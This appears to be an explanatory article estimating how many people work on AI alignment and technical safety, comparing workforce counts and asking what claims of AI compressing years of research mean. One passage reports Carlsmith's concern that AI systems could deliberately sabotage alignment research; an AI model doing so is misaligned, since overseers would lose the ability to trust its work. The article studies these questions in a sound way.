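# How many people work on AI alignment, and what "decades of alignment research in months" means against that number

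## What a workforce baseline measures

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and, in the words of Fortune (2026), "adhere to human values". It is part of technical AI safety research, the wider effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Only about 600 people did this work full-time in 2025, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Some AI companies want AI systems to take over much of alignment research, and some researchers expect such systems to do months, years or even decades of it in a far shorter time.

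In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical write-up that accompanied the AI company Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote that thousands of AI research agents running in parallel could in principle "compress months of human research into hours". The sentence leaves unclear how many people's work those months represent. Three months of research is a quarter of a year's work for one person, but 150 years' work for a field of 600. The write-up is about agents that work on a single well-specified problem, so Wen and colleagues probably meant something near the low end, but a reader who hears "months of alignment research" may well picture the whole field.

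Measuring such claims requires knowing how many people do the research now, how much work the field has done so far, and how a promised "decade" compares with those two figures. The answers depend on who counts as a researcher and how much each person counts.

### Who counts as a researcher

Government statisticians have long had rules for deciding who counts as a researcher. The international standard is the *Frascati Manual 2015*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental body that collects economic statistics. It defines researchers as "professionals engaged in the conception or creation of new knowledge" and classifies people by the tasks they perform rather than by job title, degree or seniority.

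The OECD would class an engineer on an AI company's safety team as a researcher if she designs experiments and works out what the results mean. If she writes programs and runs tests under someone else's direction, it would class her as a technician, even if her contract says "research scientist". The count of 600 does not make this distinction. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* includes teams at the large companies that work full-time on technical safety or on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), according to its author's reply to a reader, so the engineer counts as one person in either role. This is arguably better for a comparison with AI labour, because AI agents also write the code and run the experiments.

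The boundaries between subjects are also unclear. Technical AI safety includes alignment, but also tests of whether a model has dangerous abilities, security work, and AI control, which limits the damage a model could do even if its goals were bad. AI governance, the work on laws, standards, institutions and company policies for AI, falls outside the technical count. A person's employer doesn't always show which kind of work they do. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, under both technical and non-technical organizations. Someone there who designs a test for dangerous abilities does technical safety research but not, strictly, alignment research, while a colleague who drafts policy on what should follow from a failed test does neither.

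So a baseline of 600 covers technical safety as a whole. The number of people who work on alignment in the narrow sense must be smaller than the true technical total, so a "year of alignment research" in that sense is less work.

### Full-time equivalents

Many people who do research also do other work, so the OECD recommends both a headcount and a count in full-time equivalents (FTEs). An FTE figure is the hours actually spent on research in some period, usually a year, divided by the hours a full-time worker conventionally works in that period. UNESCO's *Goal 9* statistics on researchers per million inhabitants, available for more than 120 countries, use the same definition.

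A professor who spends 30% of the working year on AI safety counts as 0.3 full-time equivalent (FTE). Ten such professors add ten to a headcount but only three FTE. Counting each as a full-time researcher would overstate their effort by more than a factor of three, and leaving them all out would understate it. The OECD advises checking whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, contributes enough to include. It also caps each person at one FTE a year, which matters in a small field where the same name can appear on the web pages of a university group and a non-profit.

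Fellows in training programmes are hard to count because they come and go within the year. Someone who does full-time research for six months and then leaves counts as 0.5 FTE for that year. Suppose a programme runs two cohorts a year, each with 60 fellows who work full-time for three months. It can truthfully report 120 fellows, but a headcount would find 60 during a cohort and none between cohorts. Over the year, the programme supplies 30 FTEs. The OECD counts doctoral students who do research as researchers, but recommends including master's students only if they are paid for their research or if it takes up a substantial share of their time that can be separated from coursework.

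None of this measures skill. A fellow in the first month of a programme and the most productive scientist in the field each count as one FTE while they work full-time.

### The researcher-year

The basic unit of work follows directly. A researcher-year is the work of one full-time researcher over one year, so

researcher-years = full-time researchers × years.

Six hundred people working for one year supply 600 researcher-years. If AI systems did as much work in six months as 1,200 human researchers would, they would also supply 1,200 × 0.5 = 600 researcher-years. "Human-equivalent AI labour" means AI work expressed as the number of humans needed to match it in the same time.

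Here, a field-year means the amount of work the entire field does in a calendar year. At a headcount of 600 FTEs, a field-year is 600 researcher-years, and the AI workforce just described delivers one in half a year. The unit grows with the field, so any claim in field-years needs a headcount attached. If the human field doubled to 1,200 FTEs, the same 600 researcher-years of AI work would be only half a field-year.

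A total in researcher-years also doesn't show how the work is arranged. Parallel labour means many workers doing different tasks at the same time. Serial speed is how much faster one AI worker completes a chain of dependent steps than one human. If AI workers do work as good as a human researcher's, the human-equivalent workforce is roughly the number of copies multiplied by their speed, so different arrangements can give the same total. A project might, for example, have five steps, each of which takes a human two months and can't start until the previous one has ended.

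| Workforce | Speed relative to a human | Time worked | Researcher-years | Time to finish the five-step project |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 humans | 1× | 12 months | 600 | 10 months |
| 1,200 AI workers | 1× | 6 months | 600 | 10 months (unfinished at 6) |
| 120 AI workers | 10× | 6 months | 600 | 1 month |
| 12 AI workers | 100× | 6 months | 600 | about 3 days |

The 1,200 AI workers at human speed could run many such projects in parallel but would not finish any of them within their six months. Twelve very fast workers would finish the project in less than a week. Even this comparison overstates the benefit of speed, because it assumes that every step consists of thinking and writing. In the experiments of Wen and colleagues, training a small model took up to two hours, and an agent that thought faster would have waited just as long for the result.

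An AI agent's running time is a poor measure of how much human labour its work represents. Counting 20 working days as 0.1 FTE implies a working year of about 200 days, or some 1,600 hours at eight hours a day. An agent that worked at human pace without stopping would supply about five and a half researcher-years in a calendar year of 8,760 hours, whereas the baseline caps each person at one FTE. Wen and colleagues ran nine agents for a combined 800 hours over five days, which would be half a researcher-year if an agent-hour equalled a human hour. An agent-hour could also equal ten human hours or almost none, depending on how long competent humans would have needed for the same work, and only a comparison with humans can settle that.

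The human baseline is also changing, because researchers now work with AI tools. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who co-wrote the Anthropic write-up, mentions an informal poll from around November 2025 in which managers of alignment teams were willing to give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If their answers are taken at face value, the managers thought that 75 to 90 people with the tools were worth at least 100 without them, a gain of at least 11–33% per person. The poll was small and the choice was hypothetical, but it still means that a researcher-year in late 2025 was already partly AI work, so anyone making a claim about "a year of human research" should state whether the humans have their tools.

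Researcher-years measure the work that goes into research, not its results, so a thousand spent on a bad idea count as much as a thousand spent on a good one. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner start from the observation that automation may speed up progress towards aligned AI "but whether it does is hard to measure".

### Why anyone expects compression

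The basic case for automating alignment research is that human researchers are scarce and take years to train, while a developer with an AI system that can do the work can run as many copies as its computing power allows. Each copy may also work faster than a person. Wen and colleagues put the cost of their agents at about $22 an hour, including computing, and wrote that alignment has many more promising research directions than people to pursue them. If that is right, there would be work for the extra researchers. Companies are also working towards similar systems for AI research in general. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Fortune.

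The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the development of still more capable ones. In the other, AI systems that people can safely use speed up the work of making the next ones safe. If only the first loop starts, safety research stays at the pace of a few hundred humans while the systems they study change faster and faster. Those researchers then run out of time unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back.

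Leike, then at OpenAI, gave the idea its best-known form in 2022. He proposed that researchers could aim for a "minimum viable product", an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable successors, rather than solve the whole alignment problem themselves. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, restates this "alignment MVP" as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at or above the level of top human experts. Such a system need not be a superintelligence, and humans might still supervise it.

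Carlsmith argues that if humans could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, an AI that can safely do expert alignment research. The superintelligence could itself do that research safely, so an MVP can't be harder to build and is probably a good deal easier. With an MVP, people could do the rest of the work at least as well as before, and faster. Using AI labour therefore works whenever relying on humans alone does, and it might work where humans alone would fail. Carlsmith notes in a footnote that an AI system that merely matches top humans and is more efficient provides a speed-up and nothing more fundamental. Researcher-years are the right unit for measuring that contribution. If AI systems have ideas that no human team would reach in any amount of time, their contribution can't be converted into researcher-years.

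Carlsmith describes the view that AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe for alignment research until humans have first made radical progress on alignment. As he understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, also thinks that ordinary humans won't make that progress, so people would first have to enhance human intelligence. If either view is right, converting AI work into researcher-years produces a large number that means very little. Carlsmith thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour before anyone has seriously tried to use it, but he concedes that the attempt could fail because people may be unable to tell good AI research from bad, or because the AI systems may deliberately sabotage the work.

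Leike has become more confident. In *Alignment is not solved* he wrote that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, came to write almost all of the research code during 2025 and could run many standard experiments mostly on its own. Research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing, remains the hardest part to automate. He thinks it takes up a very small fraction of his colleagues' time, but it could still determine how valuable the rest of their work is.

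Even a trustworthy alignment MVP might not produce enough research, because its owners could have too little time or devote too little computing power and staff effort to it. Carlsmith lists this among the serious dangers. Nobody knows how much research is needed, but it is easier to estimate how much humans do each year. That estimate starts with a list of organisations and the people who work at them.

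## Counting staff organisation by organisation

Stephen McAleese, a software engineer who writes about AI safety, made the two counts that people quote most often. In September 2022, he estimated that the field had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical researchers. Three years later, in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs. The 600 technical FTEs are the baseline used here. He used much the same method for both counts, listing organisations, estimating each one's headcount from public information and adding up the estimates.

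### The 2022 count

*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) defined AI safety as work that reduces existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk that it wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. This definition excluded subjects such as the safety of self-driving cars and bias in AI systems. The article counted anyone who did AI safety work as a researcher, including engineers and analysts. It classed machine-learning experiments and conceptual research as technical, and policy research and articles about the field, including McAleese's own, as non-technical.

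He wanted to measure research capacity, so he counted two people each working 20 hours a week as one. He also counted only people who worked on AI safety full-time, which doesn't quite fit with the first rule. In practice, he seems to have counted half-time employees of safety organisations as half a person each, but excluded professors who spent half their week on safety and the rest on other subjects.

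McAleese ranked his sources from most to least reliable: web pages on which an organisation lists its researchers, answers from people who worked there, publication records, and LinkedIn's staff numbers. For DeepMind, Google's AI lab, he counted the different authors on publications tagged as safety. For OpenAI, he had to pick out the safety publications by hand. Author counts are a crude measure of a workforce because they treat someone who helped with a single paper as a full member of staff and miss engineers who are never named on one.

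McAleese gave each organisation a best guess, a lower and an upper bound, and a confidence rating. The 22 rows of the technical table add up to 277, which he rounded to 300, with a range from 99 to 558. He got the range by adding up all the lower bounds and then all the upper bounds, which is correct only if every row is wrong in the same direction. If the errors were independent, many would cancel out, and the same bounds would give a range of roughly 200 to 375. The true uncertainty is probably somewhere between the two, because some sources of error, such as a loose definition of safety, affect every row, while others, such as an outdated team page, affect only one. In the post's conclusion, McAleese suggested 100 as a conservative order-of-magnitude figure.

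The largest row in McAleese's table was "other", with 80 people, 29% of the total. It contained independent researchers, participants in training programmes, and master's and doctoral students who worked on AI safety. It began as a count of people who posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research. Thomas Kwa, a commenter, pointed out that most of them weren't independent. He checked who had written the year's top posts and found that four or five already worked at organisations on the list. McAleese then looked up everyone who had posted in the previous six months or so, removed those he had already counted, and got about 80. He gave the row a range of 15 to 150, the widest in the table.

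Readers corrected other rows as well. In the technical count, McAleese lowered the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, from 30 to 25 and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute from 15 to 10. He later added two university groups with five people between them. The non-technical rows changed more. A commenter, Mauricio, argued that several policy institutes had only a handful of staff working on AI safety and that the non-technical total should be about 55 rather than 93. McAleese removed two organisations that seemed to have no full-time researchers, lowered his figures for four others (Epoch AI went from 10 to 4), and added some he had missed, which brought the non-technical total to 86.

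These exchanges are a decent check on the method. People who knew an organisation often said its estimate was too high or too low by a factor of two, but the totals changed much less than the individual estimates. Benjamin Todd, who had himself estimated 300 technical researchers, commented that he thought his figure was more likely too high than too low.

### The 2025 dataset

For the second count, McAleese looked for organisations with Google Search and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and compiles reports. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a programme that trains new safety researchers, also shared data with him. McAleese then visited the organisations' websites. He told readers of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that he looked at each team page, at LinkedIn, and at what the organisation had produced and who was associated with it. Each final figure was "an intuitive guess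 based on this information". This time he gave no lower or upper bounds.

The technical dataset has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs. McAleese marked three of them as closed in 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at New York University, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he moved to the non-technical list. That leaves 67 active organisations and 604 FTEs.

The published table has a printed total of 645, but its rows add up to 629. The 645 dates from an earlier version that listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, with 10 and 40 FTEs. A reader noticed, McAleese agreed that it was a mistake, and the table now lists it once, with 30 FTEs. The table also has 69 rows, one fewer than the number given in the text. These errors make almost no difference to a total of "about 600".

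Some of the rows that matter most look like this next to their 2022 counterparts:

| Organisation | 2022 estimate (range) | 2025 estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | no row | 50 |
| Anthropic | 15 (5–40) | 40 |
| METR, which tests AI models' abilities | no row | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 (5–60) | 30 |
| Apart Research | 4 (3–6) | 30 |
| OpenAI | 20 (5–50) | 15 |
| CHAI | 25 (5–50) | 10 |
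| "Other" | 80 (15–150) | no row |
| Total | 277 (99–558) | 604 active |

The ten largest organisations have 287 FTEs, nearly half the total. Another 38 active organisations have five FTEs or fewer each, and together they make up about a fifth of the field. A 50% error in the count for one of these small groups changes the total by at most 2.5 FTEs, whereas the same error for the UK AI Security Institute changes it by 25.

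Many of the numbers are round. Thirty of the active rows, which account for 390 of the 604 FTEs, have staff counts that are multiples of five, about twice as many rows as one would expect by chance. Figures such as METR's 31 and Goodfire's 29 look like counts from a team page, while the UK AI Security Institute's 50 looks like a guess. Rounding by itself has little effect on the total, since rows rounded up and rows rounded down roughly cancel out, but it does make the difference between 604 and, say, 640 too small to be meaningful.

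The "other" group has no equivalent in 2025. Two individuals have rows of their own, and MATS has a row of 20, but most people without an organisation have dropped out of the count. Without "other", the 2022 total falls to 197. The organisations McAleese listed by name therefore tripled their staff between the two counts, while the headline numbers only doubled. Part of the increase comes from a longer list, and part from a wider idea of what belongs on it. Asked whether the 2025 count covered only the risk of misaligned AI, McAleese replied that it also took in areas such as AI security and evaluations, and risks such as misuse. (The growth rates he fitted to these data have problems of their own.)

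The dataset gives only a rough estimate of how many people work on alignment in the narrow sense. McAleese assigned each organisation a single category, so all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs are counted under interpretability and all 30 of DeepMind's under miscellaneous research. Excluding the organisations he labelled as evaluations, security, control or forecasting removes 137 FTEs and leaves 467. That figure still includes some people who do other work, and it omits some at the evaluation groups who do alignment research.

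The non-technical count is even less precise. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 49 organisations and 500 FTEs, but the published table has 45 rows that add up to 489. The largest are the European AI Office, with 50, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 40. Sean, a commenter who works at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, wrote that the centre's 25 FTEs covered a broad range of ethics, governance and humanities research, and that perhaps a quarter of this work was specifically relevant to risks from very advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed such fractions and might have set some too high. The baseline of 600 includes none of these people, but any technical group with broader interests poses the same problem.

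### Who the count leaves out

Several readers thought the numbers for the big AI companies were too small. One was surprised by the rows for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese said he had worked partly from the companies' research agendas and publications. He conceded that he could be underestimating companies that had grown quickly, and that many of their staff might work on safety some of the time.

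The company rows could explain a very large undercount only if they are far too low. Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have 90 FTEs in the table, 15% of the total. Doubling all four would raise the total from 604 to 694. For the total to reach 900, the four companies would need about 390 safety researchers, more than four times McAleese's estimate. This is possible, since Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) that the people focused on AI safety might fit on "a single transatlantic flight", which could mean a few hundred.

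Ben, a researcher at CHAI, made the more basic objection that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations, while a good deal of safety work happens elsewhere. He could vouch for this in universities, his own area, and expected it to be true in other places too. Some of the people McAleese missed work on safety more or less full-time but don't describe themselves that way. Ben also noted that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety groups. The technical table lists one group at a Chinese university, with 10 FTEs.

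McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the field. His table leaves out, to use his example, someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and splits her time between running ordinary benchmarks and developing new alignment methods. He said he might add an "other" category to account for such cases.

McAleese had suspected something similar earlier. In March 2024, someone on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, asked about an older figure of 400 people for safety and governance together. McAleese replied by projecting his 2022 total forward to about 580 people, technical and non-technical together. He added that academia had probably grown faster than the new organisations, in which case the real number could be much higher.

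How much part-timers add to the count depends on how many there are, which nobody in these exchanges knew. If 1,000 academics and company researchers each spent a fifth of their time on technical safety, they would supply 200 FTEs, a third of the baseline, even if none of them appeared on a safety organisation's website. If there were only 200 such people, they would supply 40. Published papers help somewhat in finding them, but a paper doesn't show how much of the year its authors spent on it.

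### How large the undercount could be

Readers offered corrections to two of the technical rows. Ben estimated that CHAI had 18 technical FTEs rather than 10, and the commenter on DeepMind put its safety team at 40 or more rather than 30. Together these corrections raise the two rows from 40 to at least 58, or by at least 45%. Other rows may also be too low, but this sample is biased because people are more likely to speak up when their own group looks too small. Estimates can vary widely even for a single, fairly well-known group. McAleese put CHAI at 30, then 25, then 10, before Ben, who had worked there, said 18.

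In a comment under his essay *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), Kidd mentioned about 150 organisations that promote AI safety, but McAleese's two lists have about 110 between them, counting those on both lists once. The median active organisation on the technical list has five FTEs, so 40 missing groups of that size would add 200 people, although some of them would be non-technical. McAleese might also have left out a few of the missing groups on purpose.

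Another reader estimated the undercount from McAleese's own revisions. The 2022 post implied that fewer than 50 people had worked on technical AI safety in 2016, and the 2025 post implied more than 100. Each new count may add people who had been in the field for years but whom McAleese had missed. If so, the newest count must be missing people too, and the reader thought past revisions pointed to an undercount of 50–100%.

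McAleese gave two possible reasons for the revision. He had added more organisations, which fits the reader's account, but he had also changed how he estimated past years. In 2022 he assumed that every organisation had grown in a straight line from its founding to its current size. In 2025 he simply gave each one its current size for every year since its founding, so DeepMind has 30 safety researchers in 2010. (He agreed with another commenter that this made the early years too high.)

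Applying the same assumption to both tables separates the two explanations. With straight-line growth from zero, the 2022 table gives about 25 people for 2016, and the 2025 table gives about 26. The jump from under 50 to over 100 therefore comes almost entirely from the new assumption. It isn't evidence that McAleese had overlooked half the field, so the reader's point doesn't support the 50–100% figure.

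The reader may still have been right that McAleese keeps finding groups late. Seventeen rows of the 2025 table are for groups that, according to its dates, already existed in 2022 but that the 2022 table neither named nor clearly covered elsewhere. They include the Stanford Center for AI Safety, with 20 FTEs, and several university labs. The seventeen rows total 117 FTEs, or 42% of the 2022 total. That is close to an upper limit for what he missed among these groups, since many have presumably grown since 2022 and some of their members may have been counted under "other". If the 2025 count also missed 42% of its own total, the true number would be about 860.

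If an undercount of 50–100% means that the true number is 1.5 to 2 times the count, 600 becomes 900 to 1,200. The lower end seems quite plausible given the missing groups and the researchers who divide their time. Reaching 1,200 would take much larger company teams, a great deal of part-time work in universities, or some of both. McAleese's data can't rule that out. In 2022 his upper bound was twice his best guess, and the same ratio in 2025 would also give about 1,200.

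At 1,200, any given amount of AI work would come to half as many field-years as it does against the baseline of 600.

### Errors in the other direction

Some of the 604 FTEs probably aren't researchers. Organisations also employ people who manage finances, hire staff and run events, and team pages don't always list them separately from the researchers. Ben also mentioned that not everyone at a safety organisation works on safety, although he expected the undercounting to outweigh this. If one in ten of the people in the table were in operations, the total would be too high by about 60.

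The clearest cases are organisations that mainly help others do research. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd lists his own employer, MATS, along with Constellation, LISA, PIBBSS and Apart Research as field-building organisations. McAleese's technical table includes all five, with 83 FTEs between them. Constellation and LISA are also hubs where people from other organisations work, so the table may count some people twice.

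It isn't clear whether these rows list employees, fellows or both. Fellows do research and should be counted, but they are easy to overcount. Kwa noted that MATS had about 31 fellows in the summer of 2022. If they stayed for three months each, they supplied fewer than 8 FTEs over the year. A fellow whose mentor works at another organisation on the list might also appear on that organisation's team page. A reader asked whether Apart's two rows were meant to separate its core team from hackathon volunteers. McAleese answered only that the duplicate was a mistake, so the remaining 30 could include a good deal of part-time work.

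The counts also include people whose work is only loosely related to the risks McAleese had in mind. In 2023 a reader of the first count doubted that even ten people at OpenAI worked entirely on long-term risks rather than nearer-term problems. The 2025 table includes forecasters at Epoch AI and several companies that sell AI security. How many of them belong there depends on how much of their work would help with more advanced systems.

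Taking out all 83 field-building FTEs to exclude people who don't do research lowers the total from 604 to 521, which probably goes too far. Applying the 50–100% correction to the remaining 521 gives about 780 to 1,040. So even after that deduction, a moderate undercount elsewhere would leave the true figure above 600.

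## Other counts and why they differ

Other people have measured the field by counting safety staff at the largest AI companies, the researchers behind each line of work, conference papers, or everyone who works on severe risks from AI. Their headcounts range from under 400 to "a few thousand", mainly because they cover different groups.

### Safety staff at the AI companies

Parmy Olson's Bloomberg column of March 2026 covers the companies whose rows McAleese's readers doubted most. She reportedly counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. These figures come from *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short summary of the column, which adds that Olson did not disclose her counting method or define "safety". Olson wrote of "a rough estimate".

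McAleese lists a combined 85 FTEs for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and does not include xAI. Replacing his 85 with Olson's 373 raises his total from 604 to 892, an increase of almost half.

Most of the gap seems to come from OpenAI. Mentat puts safety staff at roughly 200 there and at two or three at xAI. If those numbers belong to the same tally, that leaves about 170 people for Anthropic and DeepMind, so Olson's figure for those two companies is about 2.4 times McAleese's 70. Her figure for OpenAI is about 13 times his 15.

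Different definitions of safety work could produce a gap of this size. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey of the field, lists 13 safety teams at Anthropic. Some, such as interpretability and control, clearly do technical research, but others, such as trust and safety, societal impacts and model welfare, may do little or none of the kind McAleese had in mind. A single team can also do both kinds of work. Arb Research describes DeepMind's mitigations team as banning accounts and training models to refuse harmful requests. Olson's opening paragraphs mention AI's errors and its effects on mental health, so she may well have included people who work on everyday harms to users. McAleese's narrower criterion would exclude most of them.

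Still, the definition probably doesn't explain the whole gap. McAleese's 85 would be right only if fewer than a quarter of Olson's 373 did technical safety research. Arb Research lists 17 people at OpenAI, 29 at DeepMind and 23 at Anthropic under the heading "some names". A few of them probably work on policy or run much larger departments, but the list is deliberately partial and still includes more people at OpenAI than McAleese's FTE estimate for the company. His estimate of 40 for Anthropic would also mean about three people for each of the 13 teams.

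Arb Research also gives upper limits for the share of staff in safety teams at five large companies, ranging from 1% to 5%. In a workforce of 11,000, those limits would be 110 and 550 people, and Olson's 373 falls between them. McAleese's 85 would be 0.8% of that workforce. The upper limits don't rule this out, but it would put the three companies he counted close to the bottom of the range.

Real growth may also explain part of the difference, since Olson's column came out the year after McAleese's count. If half of her 373 people do technical safety research, McAleese's total becomes about 705. That correction seems more likely than the full 892, though nobody outside the companies has the data to check it.

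### Research agendas

Arb Research organised its review by research agenda, meaning a group of papers and people with similar methods or aims. The review covers about 70 agendas and gives FTE estimates for some of them. The estimates are quick judgements, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information.

Arb Research estimates 10–50 FTEs for unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge or abilities from a trained model. It estimates more than 500 "in some sense" for "iterative alignment", which adjusts a model's behaviour by training it on judgements of its output. The post-training teams at most AI companies do this work, turning a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions.

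The largest question of definition in these counts is whether those 500 people do alignment research. They try to make models pursue intended goals, but a company needs this work to have a product at all. Arb Research says the case for it as a safety strategy rests on a long list of hopeful assumptions, including that alignment is easier than the relevant capabilities. McAleese must have left most of these people out, because his rows for Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta add up to only 90. Even if all 90 did iterative alignment, those rows would omit at least 410 people, and adding them would take his total past 1,000.

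A comparison with AI labour should use the same definition of alignment research for humans and AI. An AI agent that finds a better way to train a model to follow instructions is doing the work of a post-training team. If its output counts as alignment research, the baseline should include the human team too.

Adding up the estimates for all the agendas wouldn't give a headcount, because the review's *Methodology* page says that people and work can appear under more than one agenda. Alex Cloud, for example, is listed under both unlearning and inoculation prompting, a method of asking a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it doesn't learn to misbehave more widely. Jacob Steinhardt is listed under both post-training and in-context learning.

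If a researcher works on two agendas, a proper FTE count would split their time between them. But someone who estimates an agenda's size from the names on its papers will tend to count that researcher as one full FTE on each. If the average researcher worked on two agendas, a total made this way would be twice the true number.

Even without duplicates, the wide ranges would make the total imprecise. The range for unlearning is 10 to 50 FTEs, and seventy agendas with that range would total between 700 and 3,500.

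The review also covers a slightly different field from McAleese's count. Arb Research leaves out misuse, general tests of what models can do, and automated cybersecurity, while McAleese included organisations that work on security and evaluations. So even a perfect count of the people working on the 70 agendas would miss some of his 604 and include many he didn't count.

### Papers and company publications

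Papers are easier to count than people. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examined 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. A model then rechecked the safety and ethics papers and dropped those that treated the subject only as a side note.

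| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

The remaining two years, 2021 and 2022, together had 126 safety papers. The annual number of papers therefore grew at least tenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's technical headcount only doubled.

Both growth rates can be right. The conferences grew from 6,946 accepted papers in 2020 to 20,160 in 2025, which accounts for a factor of 2.9 in the 38-fold rise since 2020. Safety's larger share of accepted papers accounts for the other factor of 13.

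Much of that larger share could come from people who were already in machine learning. A doctoral student who spends three months of the year on a paper about jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training, adds one paper but only 0.25 FTE, and she wouldn't appear on a list of staff at safety organisations. McAleese suspected he was missing this kind of part-time academic work. The rise in papers supports his suspicion, but it doesn't show how many FTEs the work adds up to.

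As AI systems became more capable, some existing kinds of research also came to count as safety. Silva defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing "highly capable systems", and put robustness research on narrower models under reliability. Few systems in 2020 would have qualified as highly capable. A researcher who attacked image classifiers that year and language models in 2025 could have moved from reliability to safety while using much the same skills.

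AI tools have probably helped people write more papers, but Leike's poll of managers implies a gain of 11–33% per person, which is far too small to explain a tenfold increase.

Counts of output can also jump because the search becomes more thorough. Arb Research's review had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025. Its *Methodology* page attributes the increase to a more thorough search as well as to growth, and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. At that rate, the 300 links in 2024 would have become about 360 in 2025. Silva's series doesn't have this problem, because the same procedure covered all six years.

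To check the language model's sorting, a second model from another company repeated it on a sample. The two models agreed in 98% of cases on which papers to keep after the first pass, and in 85% on whether safety or ethics was central to a paper. A human reviewer looked at 34 disagreements on the second question and sided with the original model in 29. Over the six years, the count is 3,172 safety papers after the looser first pass and 2,182 after the second, and both series rise in the same way. The growth is therefore well supported, but the exact number of papers depends on how strictly one defines a safety paper.

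Silva and Oduro deliberately defined AI safety narrowly. They argue that the dominant idea of AI safety ignores racial harm, and found that none of the 2,182 safety papers named Black or African-diaspora communities. Their definition puts most research on discrimination and privacy in the ethics category, which has 4,226 papers. Counting all harm to people as a safety matter would make the field about three times as large.

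No standard rate exists for converting papers into researcher-years. The 1,282 safety papers of 2025 would represent about 320 researcher-years if the average paper took a quarter of a researcher-year, and 1,282 if it took a full one. That range is from about half of McAleese's total to about double it, so the paper count doesn't show how large his undercount is.

They also miss whole kinds of work. Only 11 of the papers from all six years were mainly about tests for dangerous capabilities, and only two were mainly about AI control. McAleese classed the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Apollo Research as evaluation groups and listed 100 FTEs across the three, a sixth of his total. Some of their work may fall under Silva's other categories, but much of it evidently never goes to these conferences.

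*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) looks at what the companies themselves publish. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles alone which were about safety. He then fitted a curve to the safety share of each company's publications over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

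The fall at Anthropic surprised Finke, but a reader pointed out that much of the company's safety work appears only on a separate alignment blog, which he hadn't included. Finke agreed that he would need to add it. Another reader objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, a gap that collecting more publications can't fix. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which makes its safety share look smaller compared with the other companies'.

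A rough check suggests that publications greatly overstate the share of staff who work on safety. Olson's figure for that share is 3.4% across the four companies. If the same share of OpenAI's 59 posts since 2016 were about safety, there would be two, but Arb Research lists 13 safety outputs from OpenAI for a single year. Safety's share of a company's publications would also rise if the company stopped publishing its commercial research, even if no one joined a safety team.

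### Everyone who works on AI risk

In December 2022, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours estimated that about 400 people worked on the most serious risks from AI, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, and the others worked on strategy, governance or advocacy.

It reached that number by combining three estimates. One started from AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field. Another adapted an estimate by Gavin Leech that included a share of academic computer science. The last was McAleese's 2022 count with some organisations reclassified.

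| Starting point | Technical FTEs: mean (90% interval) | Governance and strategy FTEs: mean (90% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Leech's estimate | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| McAleese's count | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |
| Geometric mean | 312 | 107 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product. A single high figure affects it less than it affects an ordinary average, which would be 348 for the technical column. The two geometric means add up to 419, which is where "around 400" comes from.

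The technical part of this estimate, about 300, almost exactly matches McAleese's rounded total for 2022. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because his count was one of the three inputs, and of the other two, one was higher and one was lower.

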